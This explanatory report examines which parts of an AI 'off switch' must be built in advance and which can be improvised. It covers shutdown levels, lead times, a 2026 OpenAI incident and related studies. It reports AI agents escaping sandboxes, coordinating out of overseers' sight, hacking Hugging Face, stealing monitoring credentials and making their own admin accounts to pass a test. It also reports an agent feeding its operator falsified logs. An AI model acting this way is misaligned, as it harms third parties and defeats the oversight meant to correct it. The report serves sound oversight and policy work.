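# Halting AI: which parts must be built in advance and which can be set up on short notice

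## What halting AI involves

Halting AI means stopping specified kinds of AI development or use, by order or by agreement. A halt can last a few hours or several decades, and it can cover a single system, one country's laboratories or the whole world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives four reasons why governments might want one: people could lose control of a powerful system, terrorists or criminals could misuse one, an AI arms race could end in war, and a small group could use AI to gather extreme power. People who disagree about whether these dangers justify a halt can still work out what carrying one out would require.

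The means of halting AI on demand are called an off switch. The term comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The nonprofit's governance team argues for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. An off switch has technical, legal and institutional parts, and the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control it. It could have settings for halts of different lengths or of different activities. Barnett and Scher expect support from people who do not share their view of the risk, because building an off switch does not commit anyone to using it. They concede that a government could abuse it for authoritarian ends, but they think that careful design and joint enforcement by many states would reduce that danger.

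A kill switch is a means of shutting down a single AI system. The phrase comes from industrial safety, where automatic systems stop a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (*What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). An off switch would include kill switches, but also many things that aren't literally switches, such as a drafted legal order, a register of chips or a team of inspectors.

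### Models, chips and data centres

Developers train an AI model by running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, often for months, while a mathematical procedure gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model behaves and can add new abilities. Customers can do some post-training too, by fine-tuning a finished model for their own purposes.

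A model's weights are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, even after the original is deleted.

Running a trained model is called inference. Every answer from a chatbot requires inference, and so does every step an AI agent takes. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

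Training and inference both need compute (processing power), which comes mostly from specialised chips. Most of these chips are in data centres, large buildings with the electricity, cooling and network links that thousands of chips require. Some AI developers own data centres, while others rent capacity from cloud providers or from colocation operators, who run a building and lease parts of it to other firms.

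Compute matters to a halt because it is the most physical ingredient of AI. Barnett and Scher point out that outsiders can detect and count large numbers of chips, that advanced training needs many of them, and that few companies make them. They add that this may not last, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires and more countries may learn to make the chips. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) observes that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. An authority that can stop large training runs may therefore be unable to stop a model that already exists. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues treat restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities.

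### Three stages, and the question they raise

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first, which they call acute risk mitigation, amounts to emergency response. For example, a model might have copied itself out of its developer's servers and begun to gather resources, and people would have to stop it before it did worse. This stage includes emergency shutdown, which means quickly stopping a particular system that is causing or about to cause serious harm. Governments could skip this stage by halting before any emergency occurred, but Barnett and colleagues suspect that it may take an emergency to make governments consider a halt at all.

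A short-term pause of months to years comes next. It allows time to prepare the mechanisms for a lasting halt, which will not be ready on the first day. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause alone for a while if its companies held a large enough lead, and could use that time to negotiate with other countries. If the lead were small, China would have to pause too.

The last stage is a moratorium lasting years, possibly decades, until researchers had good grounds for thinking that development could resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher cite as precedents the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, but admit that neither is a close match. The technologies in such cases often promised modest short-term gains, whereas AI is likely to be very useful to economies and armies well before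 its development would have to stop. AI also runs on equipment with many harmless uses, so inspectors would have more trouble telling forbidden activities from permitted ones.

The stages have very different requirements. An emergency shutdown has to work within hours or less, but it may need to stop only one system, often with help from the company that runs it. A moratorium can take effect more slowly, but it then has to hold for years against companies and states with strong reasons to cheat. Equipment and laws that work for one may be useless for the other, and some take far longer to create than any emergency would allow.

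In their May 2025 agenda of about 400 questions, Barnett and Scher ask which components of an off switch people must build long before anyone needs them, and which they could put in place "with limited notice". This question falls under a broader one about the detailed design of an off switch, which they mark as especially important because plans for an off switch still lack a concrete goal. Alongside it, they ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and what the smallest off switch worth having would be, perhaps one that works only inside the United States. The agenda doesn't answer these questions.

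### Five jobs in any halt

Halting AI for any length of time involves five tasks: noticing the danger, deciding to act, finding the systems in question, stopping them, and checking that they stay stopped.

A scenario in a white paper by Colgan and colleagues, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab and elsewhere, shows how each job can go wrong. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

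**Notice.** The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it falsified logs. Someone outside the firm, such as a hospital's security staff, would probably have to raise the alarm. Current practice is poorly suited to this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by AI developers, with little checking by independent evaluators. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

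**Decide.** If the hospital's staff trace the intrusion to an AI agent, someone must decide whether the agent is out of control or the firm behind it is committing fraud. Somani and colleagues define a loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The people deciding would have incomplete information and a lot to lose from a false alarm. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that there are incentives not to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage.

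**Find.** Investigators now need to know which machines the agent runs on. With luck, they can trace its IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) to the colocation data centre. Barnett and colleagues also consider an AI that has spread to personal computers or to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and judge that tracking it down could be effectively impossible. The investigators would also have no official map to consult. According to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

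**Stop.** Once the machines have been located, stopping them can be simple. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall, though he called doing this globally almost impossible. The firm can shut down its agent, and if it won't, the data centre operator can cut off the servers. If the operator also refuses, the authorities would need a court order, which takes time.

After the servers are shut down, responders need to check whether the cause of the incident remains. An agent may have spent weeks creating credentials for itself, the passwords and digital keys that open other people's systems, and nobody may have a complete list of them. Someone may also hold a second copy of the weights. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops the incident, from threat neutralization, which removes its cause, and argues that lifting containment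 before neutralization is complete restores the conditions that existed before containment. An AI system working against people might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once the restrictions end. If the incident came instead from many systems interacting too fast for people to follow, disabling whatever coordinated them might be enough to neutralize the threat.

A moratorium requires the same five jobs on a different scale. The danger might show up in test results instead of a break-in, and governments would make the decision. Finding the systems would mean locating chips in many countries. The last job becomes verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to the halt, and it continues for as long as the halt does.

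### Where a system can be stopped, and by whom

"Stop" in the Brown scenario could mean several acts by several firms. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, sorts the possible acts by level, from the physical infrastructure under an AI system up to the software through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party that has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order. That party need not be the company that developed or owns the AI.

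Feldgoise and colleagues also distinguish surgical actions from blunt ones. An operator can block a single network address or cut the links between many, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions do more collateral damage, so they suggest looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will end the incident. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial chatbot. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require broader measures at several levels, and more coordination among the firms that control those levels.

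The table below lists six levels. Its controlling parties and weaknesses follow the escalation ladder of Colgan and colleagues, except at the chip level.

| Level | What stopping means there | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Shut down the model itself | The developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer does not control |
| Account | Revoke credentials and access | The developer or the cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
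| Network | Block addresses or cut connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, the colocation operator | Blocking every path means reaching many private firms, and one missed path is a problem |
| Chip | Disconnect individual chips | Whoever operates the hardware | Powerful systems run across many machines |
| Data centre | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
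| Power supply | Cut the facility off from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the facility running |

Private firms control nearly everything in the third column, so an official who wants to stop a system must know which firm to call and be able to make it act. The right firm depends on the level. Colgan and colleagues put electricity last on their ladder because cutting it is the least precise and most costly response. They also warn against treating the failures as independent, since a capable system could cause several at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or compromising the computers that would carry it out.

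Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might need a message from the authorities every minute to keep working. That would shift control over shutting down the chips from the operator to a government, but only for chips built with the feature.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In May 2025 Barnett and Scher wrote that the world lacked the consensus and political will for a halt, and asked only that it keep the option open. Events in 2026 drew wider attention to the question. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that in July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a technology company, and that two members of Congress promptly introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside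 companies, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and Hall records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. By then, according to a poll cited in Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. But in late October Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough to stop it.

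## How to tell a long-lead part from a short-notice part

Whether people must build a part of an off switch in advance depends on three lengths of time. The part's lead time runs from the decision to build it until it works. Warning time runs from the first accepted sign that the world needs a halt until the halt must take effect. Officials use up some of the warning in deciding what to do, and the builders get whatever remains. They must therefore start early on any part for which:

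lead time at maximum effort > warning time − decision time

A part that meets this condition is long-lead. A short-notice part is one that people can set up in the time left, using what already exists.

Suppose a system for monitoring data centres would take 24 months to build at an ordinary pace, or 14 months in a crash programme with all the money and priority it can use. If governments get 6 months' warning and spend 1 month deciding, they have 5 months left to build. The other 9 months of crash-programme work (14 − 5) must be finished before the warning comes. Hardly anyone runs a crash programme before a warning, so that work would usually be done at the ordinary pace. If the work speeds up evenly in a crash programme, this portion would take about 15 months at the ordinary pace (24 × 9/14 = 15.4). A government that allowed only 9 months for it would start about six months too late.

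Making the decision a month sooner saves as much time as cutting a month from the crash programme, and it usually costs less. Lead times also add up when one part depends on another. If listing a country's data centres takes four months and placing inspectors in them takes three more, the work takes seven months in total and will not fit into five, even though each job would on its own.

Nobody will know the warning time beforehand, and planning for the average can leave far too little time to build. Suppose warnings of 2 months and 12 months are equally likely, and the decision again takes 1 month. The average warning of 7 months would leave 6 months for building, enough for a part that takes 5, but there is a 50% chance that the builders would have only 1 month.

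Whether a part is long-lead or short-notice can also depend on the danger. A court order that takes three days is a short-notice part of a moratorium, because governments might debate the moratorium for months. But three days could be far too long if an escaped system is copying itself, and legislators would need to have created a faster legal power beforehand.

### What makes lead times long

Money helps most when the work can be split into many similar jobs done at the same time, such as training inspectors or installing cameras. It helps less with replacing hardware. If a reporting feature has to be built into the chip, older chips stay outside the system until their owners replace them, and factories can make only so many new ones a year. Designing the new chip also takes time. A factory needs months to make a trial batch, and if engineers find a fault, they have to change the design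 and wait for another batch. Extra money can fund several designs at once, but it can't make any one batch arrive much sooner.

Fear speeds up legislation more than money does. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, while ordinary bills can take years or fail. A legislature may move quickly once a danger is obvious, but by then the warning time has already begun, and a law written in a few weeks gets little scrutiny.

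Trust between rivals may be the hardest thing to build quickly. Barnett and Scher note that if countries want control features in AI chips, each will need to be sure that nobody has hidden a backdoor in them, and governments will have to take part in the testing. They also ask how officials could build back-channel relationships now, and how to make a halt more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later. Even with enough money for sensors and inspectors, a rival won't believe the readings until its own experts have examined the equipment and watched it work.

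Unfinished research has the least predictable lead time. If nobody has a working prototype, a bigger budget pays for more attempts, but nobody can promise when one will succeed.

### Permanent losses and dormant parts

Some losses cannot be reversed. Once a model's weights have leaked, no authority can be sure of deleting every copy, and nobody can withdraw an algorithmic insight once it is published. Security against such losses has to be working before a leak, which may happen before anyone has accepted a warning. Chips that have spread are easier to recover, since governments could trace many of them and buy them back, but the cost grows as more chips spread. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how the world can avoid drifting into a position where a moratorium is harder to achieve, for instance because critical knowledge or chips have proliferated.

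Dormant parts are at the other extreme. People prepare them in advance and leave them unused until a halt. Examples include a drafted order and a statute that takes effect when a defined event occurs. Barnett and Scher propose drafting an initial agreement that countries could use to monitor compute, with the institutions and the timing of checks already worked out. They also suggest war games, which would show officials where a plan fails. A few lawyers and engineers can do much of this work. Someone then has to keep it current, because contacts change jobs and a threshold based on training compute becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

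Dormant parts can save time in deciding to act as well as in building. The measures in Barnett and colleagues' *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* include measurable capability levels, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, that trigger specific responses. If governments have already agreed what a given test result requires, they only have to argue about whether the result is real. Such preparation takes little enough effort to be worth doing even for parts that officials could probably improvise.

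### The readiness grades of 2025

The paper also includes a table of 35 technical interventions, each graded for technological readiness. Fifteen received a high grade, which means that no technological hurdle stands in the way. Twelve received a medium grade, which means that real-world use would take significant effort. Eight received a low grade, which means that even functional prototypes are lacking and important aspects remain undefined. The grades describe the state of the technology in July 2025, and Barnett and colleagues call them preliminary.

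| Area | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Track shipments; inspect data centres periodically; monitor data centres continuously | Gather chips in declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Watch for new chip factories; verifiably shut factories down | Control equipment and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain the required control features |
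| Use of compute | Set compute thresholds; monitor or restrict use at the data centre | Set capability thresholds; decide which data centres to monitor; make inference-only chips | Monitor or restrict use through chip features, through software, or on consumer hardware |
| Developers and models | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
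| Spread of models and knowledge | Controlled access for selected users; limits on open release | Security for weights; security for algorithmic secrets | Models that run only on specific hardware; models that nobody can fine-tune |
| Research | Track key researchers; bar models from helping with algorithmic research | Ban specified lines of research; monitor researchers' work | None |

Barnett and colleagues also assessed which interventions five published or new plans for restricting AI would require. They concluded that most of the plans rely on some interventions with low readiness, which is one reason they want work on chip features to start before anyone needs them.

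Some parts in the high column still need an early start. The grades concern technology alone, and a part that needs no invention can still take years because of law, staffing or diplomacy. Tracking chip shipments gets a high grade because governments could ask manufacturers and distributors where the chips went. Yet Barnett and colleagues urge that international tracking begin soon, since it "will only become more difficult if delayed". A government might get sellers to report new sales within weeks, but it would also have to trace chips from earlier sales, which may have changed hands several times. Each month without a register adds to the number of chips to trace.

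Espionage also gets a high grade, although recruiting a source inside a foreign laboratory can take years. Yet someone may be able to do a rough version of a medium-grade job in a day. For example, a government in a hurry could decide which data centres to monitor by picking a level of electricity use and including every site above it. The list would contain many harmless sites and miss some dangerous ones, but officials could use it as a starting point.

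### The grounding of US aircraft in 2001

A halt that looks improvised can depend on decades of preparation. On 11 September 2001 Ben Sliney was working his first day as national operations manager at the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Minutes after the third hijacked plane struck the Pentagon, he ordered aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. No one had given such an order before. The 9/11 Commission found that about 4,500 commercial and private aircraft soon landed without incident. Shortly after noon the skies were clear of almost all civilian traffic.

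Sliney could improvise the order because the network for carrying it out already existed. The federal government had run air traffic control centres since the 1930s. By 2001 controllers had radar and radio contact with pilots, a command centre that could reach every facility, and long practice in guiding diverted planes to other airports. Pilots had a legal duty to follow their instructions. Under the test, the order was a short-notice part and the network was a long-lead part, which the country had built and maintained because it used the network every day.

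No such network exists for AI. An official who wanted to give the same order to data centres would have no map of where the chips are and no single command centre for reaching the operators.

Grounding aircraft was also easier for reasons unrelated to preparation. Every pilot had to land within hours anyway, before running out of fuel, and almost all of them wanted to obey. The control network worked much less well against the hijackers. They switched off the transponders, which identify a plane to controllers, on three of the four aircraft they seized, and controllers lost track of the plane that later hit the Pentagon. A register of chips might fail in a similar way against an operator, or an AI system, that was trying to hide.

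### Crude and selective halts

Sliney's order was crude because it applied to thousands of planes that posed no danger. Letting the safe ones fly again took much longer than bringing them all down. Airlines resumed limited service on 13 September under new security rules, and Reagan National Airport, close to the centre of Washington, stayed shut until 4 October.

AI presents the same choice. Barnett and colleagues write that a government could shut off chips completely or permit some verified workloads, depending on how far verification methods have developed. For a crude halt, authorities need to know where the chips are and be able to disconnect them. A selective halt also requires a way to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones, preferably without exposing operators' trade secrets.

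Some methods lie between the two. Barnett and Scher suggest monitoring a data centre's power use or restricting the interconnect, the links through which its chips exchange data. Training a frontier model typically requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas many inference jobs need only a few. Slow links would hamper large training runs and leave much ordinary use unaffected, but they would do little against a dangerous model already running. Where a government has more access and trust, cloud providers could use software that classifies their customers' jobs. But Barnett and colleagues give software monitoring a low grade and warn that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

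A crude halt, which switches everything off, takes little preparation but causes a lot of disruption. It would interrupt hospitals and businesses along with the dangerous work, and the losses would mount each day. Officials are likely to hesitate over those losses, so even a crude halt with a very short lead time may take very long to order. They might also lift it too early. A selective halt is less disruptive, which makes it easier to order and sustain, but much of the preparation has to happen in advance. Delay also makes it harder to be selective. Barnett and colleagues expect that regulating dangerous AI after its deployment will require much more invasive measures, and may be impossible.

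A crude pause can also come first and give engineers time to build the means for a selective halt, much as Barnett and Scher intend their short-term pause to provide time for a lasting moratorium. In the earlier example, a six-month pause would increase the time available for building from 5 months to 11 and cut the work needed beforehand from 9 months to 3. The pause helps only if the parts it needs are ready and competitors don't use the six months to catch up.

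Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a pause by one country could begin the process but not complete it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to whom Lifland was replying, considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) instead calls for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

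### How much warning there might be

If an AI system escapes, people may have only hours to act. For a slower danger, such as AI that improves itself with little human input, the warning time depends on how fast the technology is advancing and how soon outsiders find out.

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish figures on both. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude worked alongside people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal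 platform at any one time.

Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the company's pace by interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Their central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The public can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The acceleration also looks smaller, at 1.4 times, when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is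 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for AI progress to double in speed, researchers must become much more than twice as productive. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra raises the labour figure to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries are made first, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If better models then speed up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts, within a year.

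Other forecasts allow slightly longer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought some models might be able to improve themselves independently within two years. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. A 14-month crash programme that began in December 2026 would finish in February 2028.

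These dates could be wrong in either direction. A shortage of computing power or good ideas might slow progress, but recent forecasts have underestimated its speed. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The warning time will be shorter than the time until the danger arrives, because it starts only when the people in charge accept a sign of it. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets a threshold for dramatic acceleration when its progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic stated in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company conceded that the speedup might plausibly exceed that factor, and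 METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after 15 July. Anthropic was still saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra judged that it already had.

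If it takes that long to recognise a sign at a company that let evaluators in, governments could lose more than half of a six-month warning before they began deciding what to do. It would help if companies regularly published figures like Anthropic's. It would also help if they gave independent evaluators permanent access, which Anthropic says it plans to do.

The systems that a halt must control will keep changing while the controls are being built. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, tasks would become about 11 times as long during a 14-month crash programme and 64 times as long during a 24-month project at the ordinary pace. Engineers would have to design the monitoring system for models far more capable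 than any they could test it on. AI may also shorten some lead times, since it can write much of the monitoring software, but it will help less with parts that depend on replacing chips, passing laws or persuading a rival.

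## Stopping a model at the companies that run it

AI companies start and stop models every day, so they already have the quickest parts of an off switch. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew both models from every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Executives had less than 90 minutes to do it, according to a press report quoted in OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling.

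An emergency shutdown would require more of a developer than this order required of Anthropic. The order concerned access, so Anthropic didn't have to stop every copy of the models or find any agents that had escaped its control, and its customers could switch to its other models.

### The shutdown sequence

A developer would begin by stopping inference. Requests to a hosted model pass through software that sends each one to a machine holding the weights. An engineer can set that software to refuse requests for one model and then end the processes that run it. This takes minutes, and companies already do it when they retire an old version.

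Next, staff revoke accounts and credentials. Blocking an account stops one customer, while revoking an agent's credentials locks it out of the systems it was using, even if a copy of the model is still running somewhere. Companies already sell tools for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. But a firm can revoke only the credentials it issued, so it has to call the firms that issued the others.

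Suspending the agents is a separate job. An agent can't choose its next action without inference, but anything it has already started, such as a scheduled task or a program on a rented server, keeps running. Responders have to find and stop each one.

Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so staff can halt a job within minutes and lose only the work since the last save. Halting training matters for containment as well as for slowing progress. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting tasks and earning rewards for success. It often uses real tools for these tasks, so it can do damage during training.

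Staff must also preserve the weights and logs for investigators. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep both after certain incidents, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Staff have to put the files in storage that very few people can open, because anyone with a copy of the weights could restart the model. They have to do this before they rebuild the affected machines, since rebuilding can erase evidence.

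Finally, staff have to confirm that no copy is still running. They compare their records of where copies should be with what the machines are doing, and look for chip use that no known job explains. This can take days because some copies may not be in the records.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The escape of OpenAI's models in July tested most of these steps. The company was running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these problems looked for the answers elsewhere.

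The agents used flaws in a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some of its private code. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 took a direct part in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

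OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. It acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realize that agents had been communicating with one another. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI had lifted containment before neutralizing the threat.

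The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July.

| When (UTC) | What happened | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by internal accounts | – |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
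| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs, removes 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and connects the activity to Hugging Face | 1 day |
| 23 July | Staff report all work with this family of models shut down and its weights locked away | 4 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more checkpoint, which had seen little use | 10 days |

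Five and a half hours is slow for a job that takes minutes, but noticing the problem took far longer. The main intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

This was also a fairly easy case, because OpenAI controlled the machines and the weights, and no customer depended on the research model. The company attributes the agents' behaviour to their efforts to pass the test. Agents trying to avoid a shutdown might have used the stolen credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

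After the incident, OpenAI halted much more than the models involved. It paused inference in its research clusters for any frontier model that could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before letting it restart. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run and many other workloads were still paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company can evidently halt much of its own research within days if its leaders want to. Restarting safely took much longer, because engineers had to build better isolation first.

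### What fails without preparation

The checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July shows why a developer needs an inventory of the model versions it is running. A single research model can have many checkpoints and derivatives, and different teams may be running them for different purposes. Keeping track is easy if every job must register which weights it uses before it starts. Reconstructing the list in an emergency is slow, and nobody can be sure the result is complete. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

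The inventory has to cover credentials too, including those that agents have stolen or made for themselves. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this. The agents had also collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and only Hugging Face or those users, not OpenAI, could cancel them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had revoked the affected credentials, begun replacing others as a precaution, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes.

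Copies on other organisations' machines are even harder to stop. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no view of them, no technical control over them and no kill switch (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). The filing covered classified military networks, which are closed to outsiders by design. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since it was contesting the Pentagon's claim that the company was a supply-chain risk. Still, the case shows why some customers won't want a developer to have a remote switch, because whoever controls it could turn off their systems in the middle of an operation.

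For less sensitive customers, a developer could write a right of suspension into the licence and supply the model in a form that stops working unless the developer renews its authorisation. Both have to be in place before delivery, because a developer that has already handed over an ordinary copy can only ask the licensee to turn it off. When a cloud provider hosts the model, the developer also needs a named contact there and an agreed procedure, because the provider's staff may have to carry out part of the shutdown.

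The model must not be able to reach the controls used to shut it down. Within three hours of the alert on 19 July, agents held credentials for the tool that had raised it, and they later gained administrator control of the cluster they were running on. If the same accounts control both a job and its shutdown, an agent that takes over those accounts may be able to block the shutdown or restart itself afterwards. It would be safer to put the shutdown controls on separate accounts and a separate network, and to require a person to carry out some steps by hand. Engineers can't add this quickly, because they would have to redesign how staff log in to and manage thousands of machines.

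Regular tests would show whether these measures work. A company could order a full shutdown of a running model without warning the team that uses it, and time each step until staff confirm that the last copy has stopped. It could also plant a harmless unregistered copy to see whether anyone finds it.

The closest thing to an outside test so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority (METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026)). METR also expected such deployments to become much harder to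 stop within months. The companies could redact information about themselves or quietly drop out, so the exercise was not designed to hold them to account. In July, OpenAI did stop the agents once it made doing so a priority, which is consistent with METR's conclusion.

### What companies have committed to

Most leading developers have published safety policies that set out when they would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists conditions for halting deployment and development among the elements they share. Companies usually commit to halting if a dangerous capability appears before adequate safeguards are ready. A company could keep that commitment without being able to stop anything quickly, because its staff would have time to see the problem coming.

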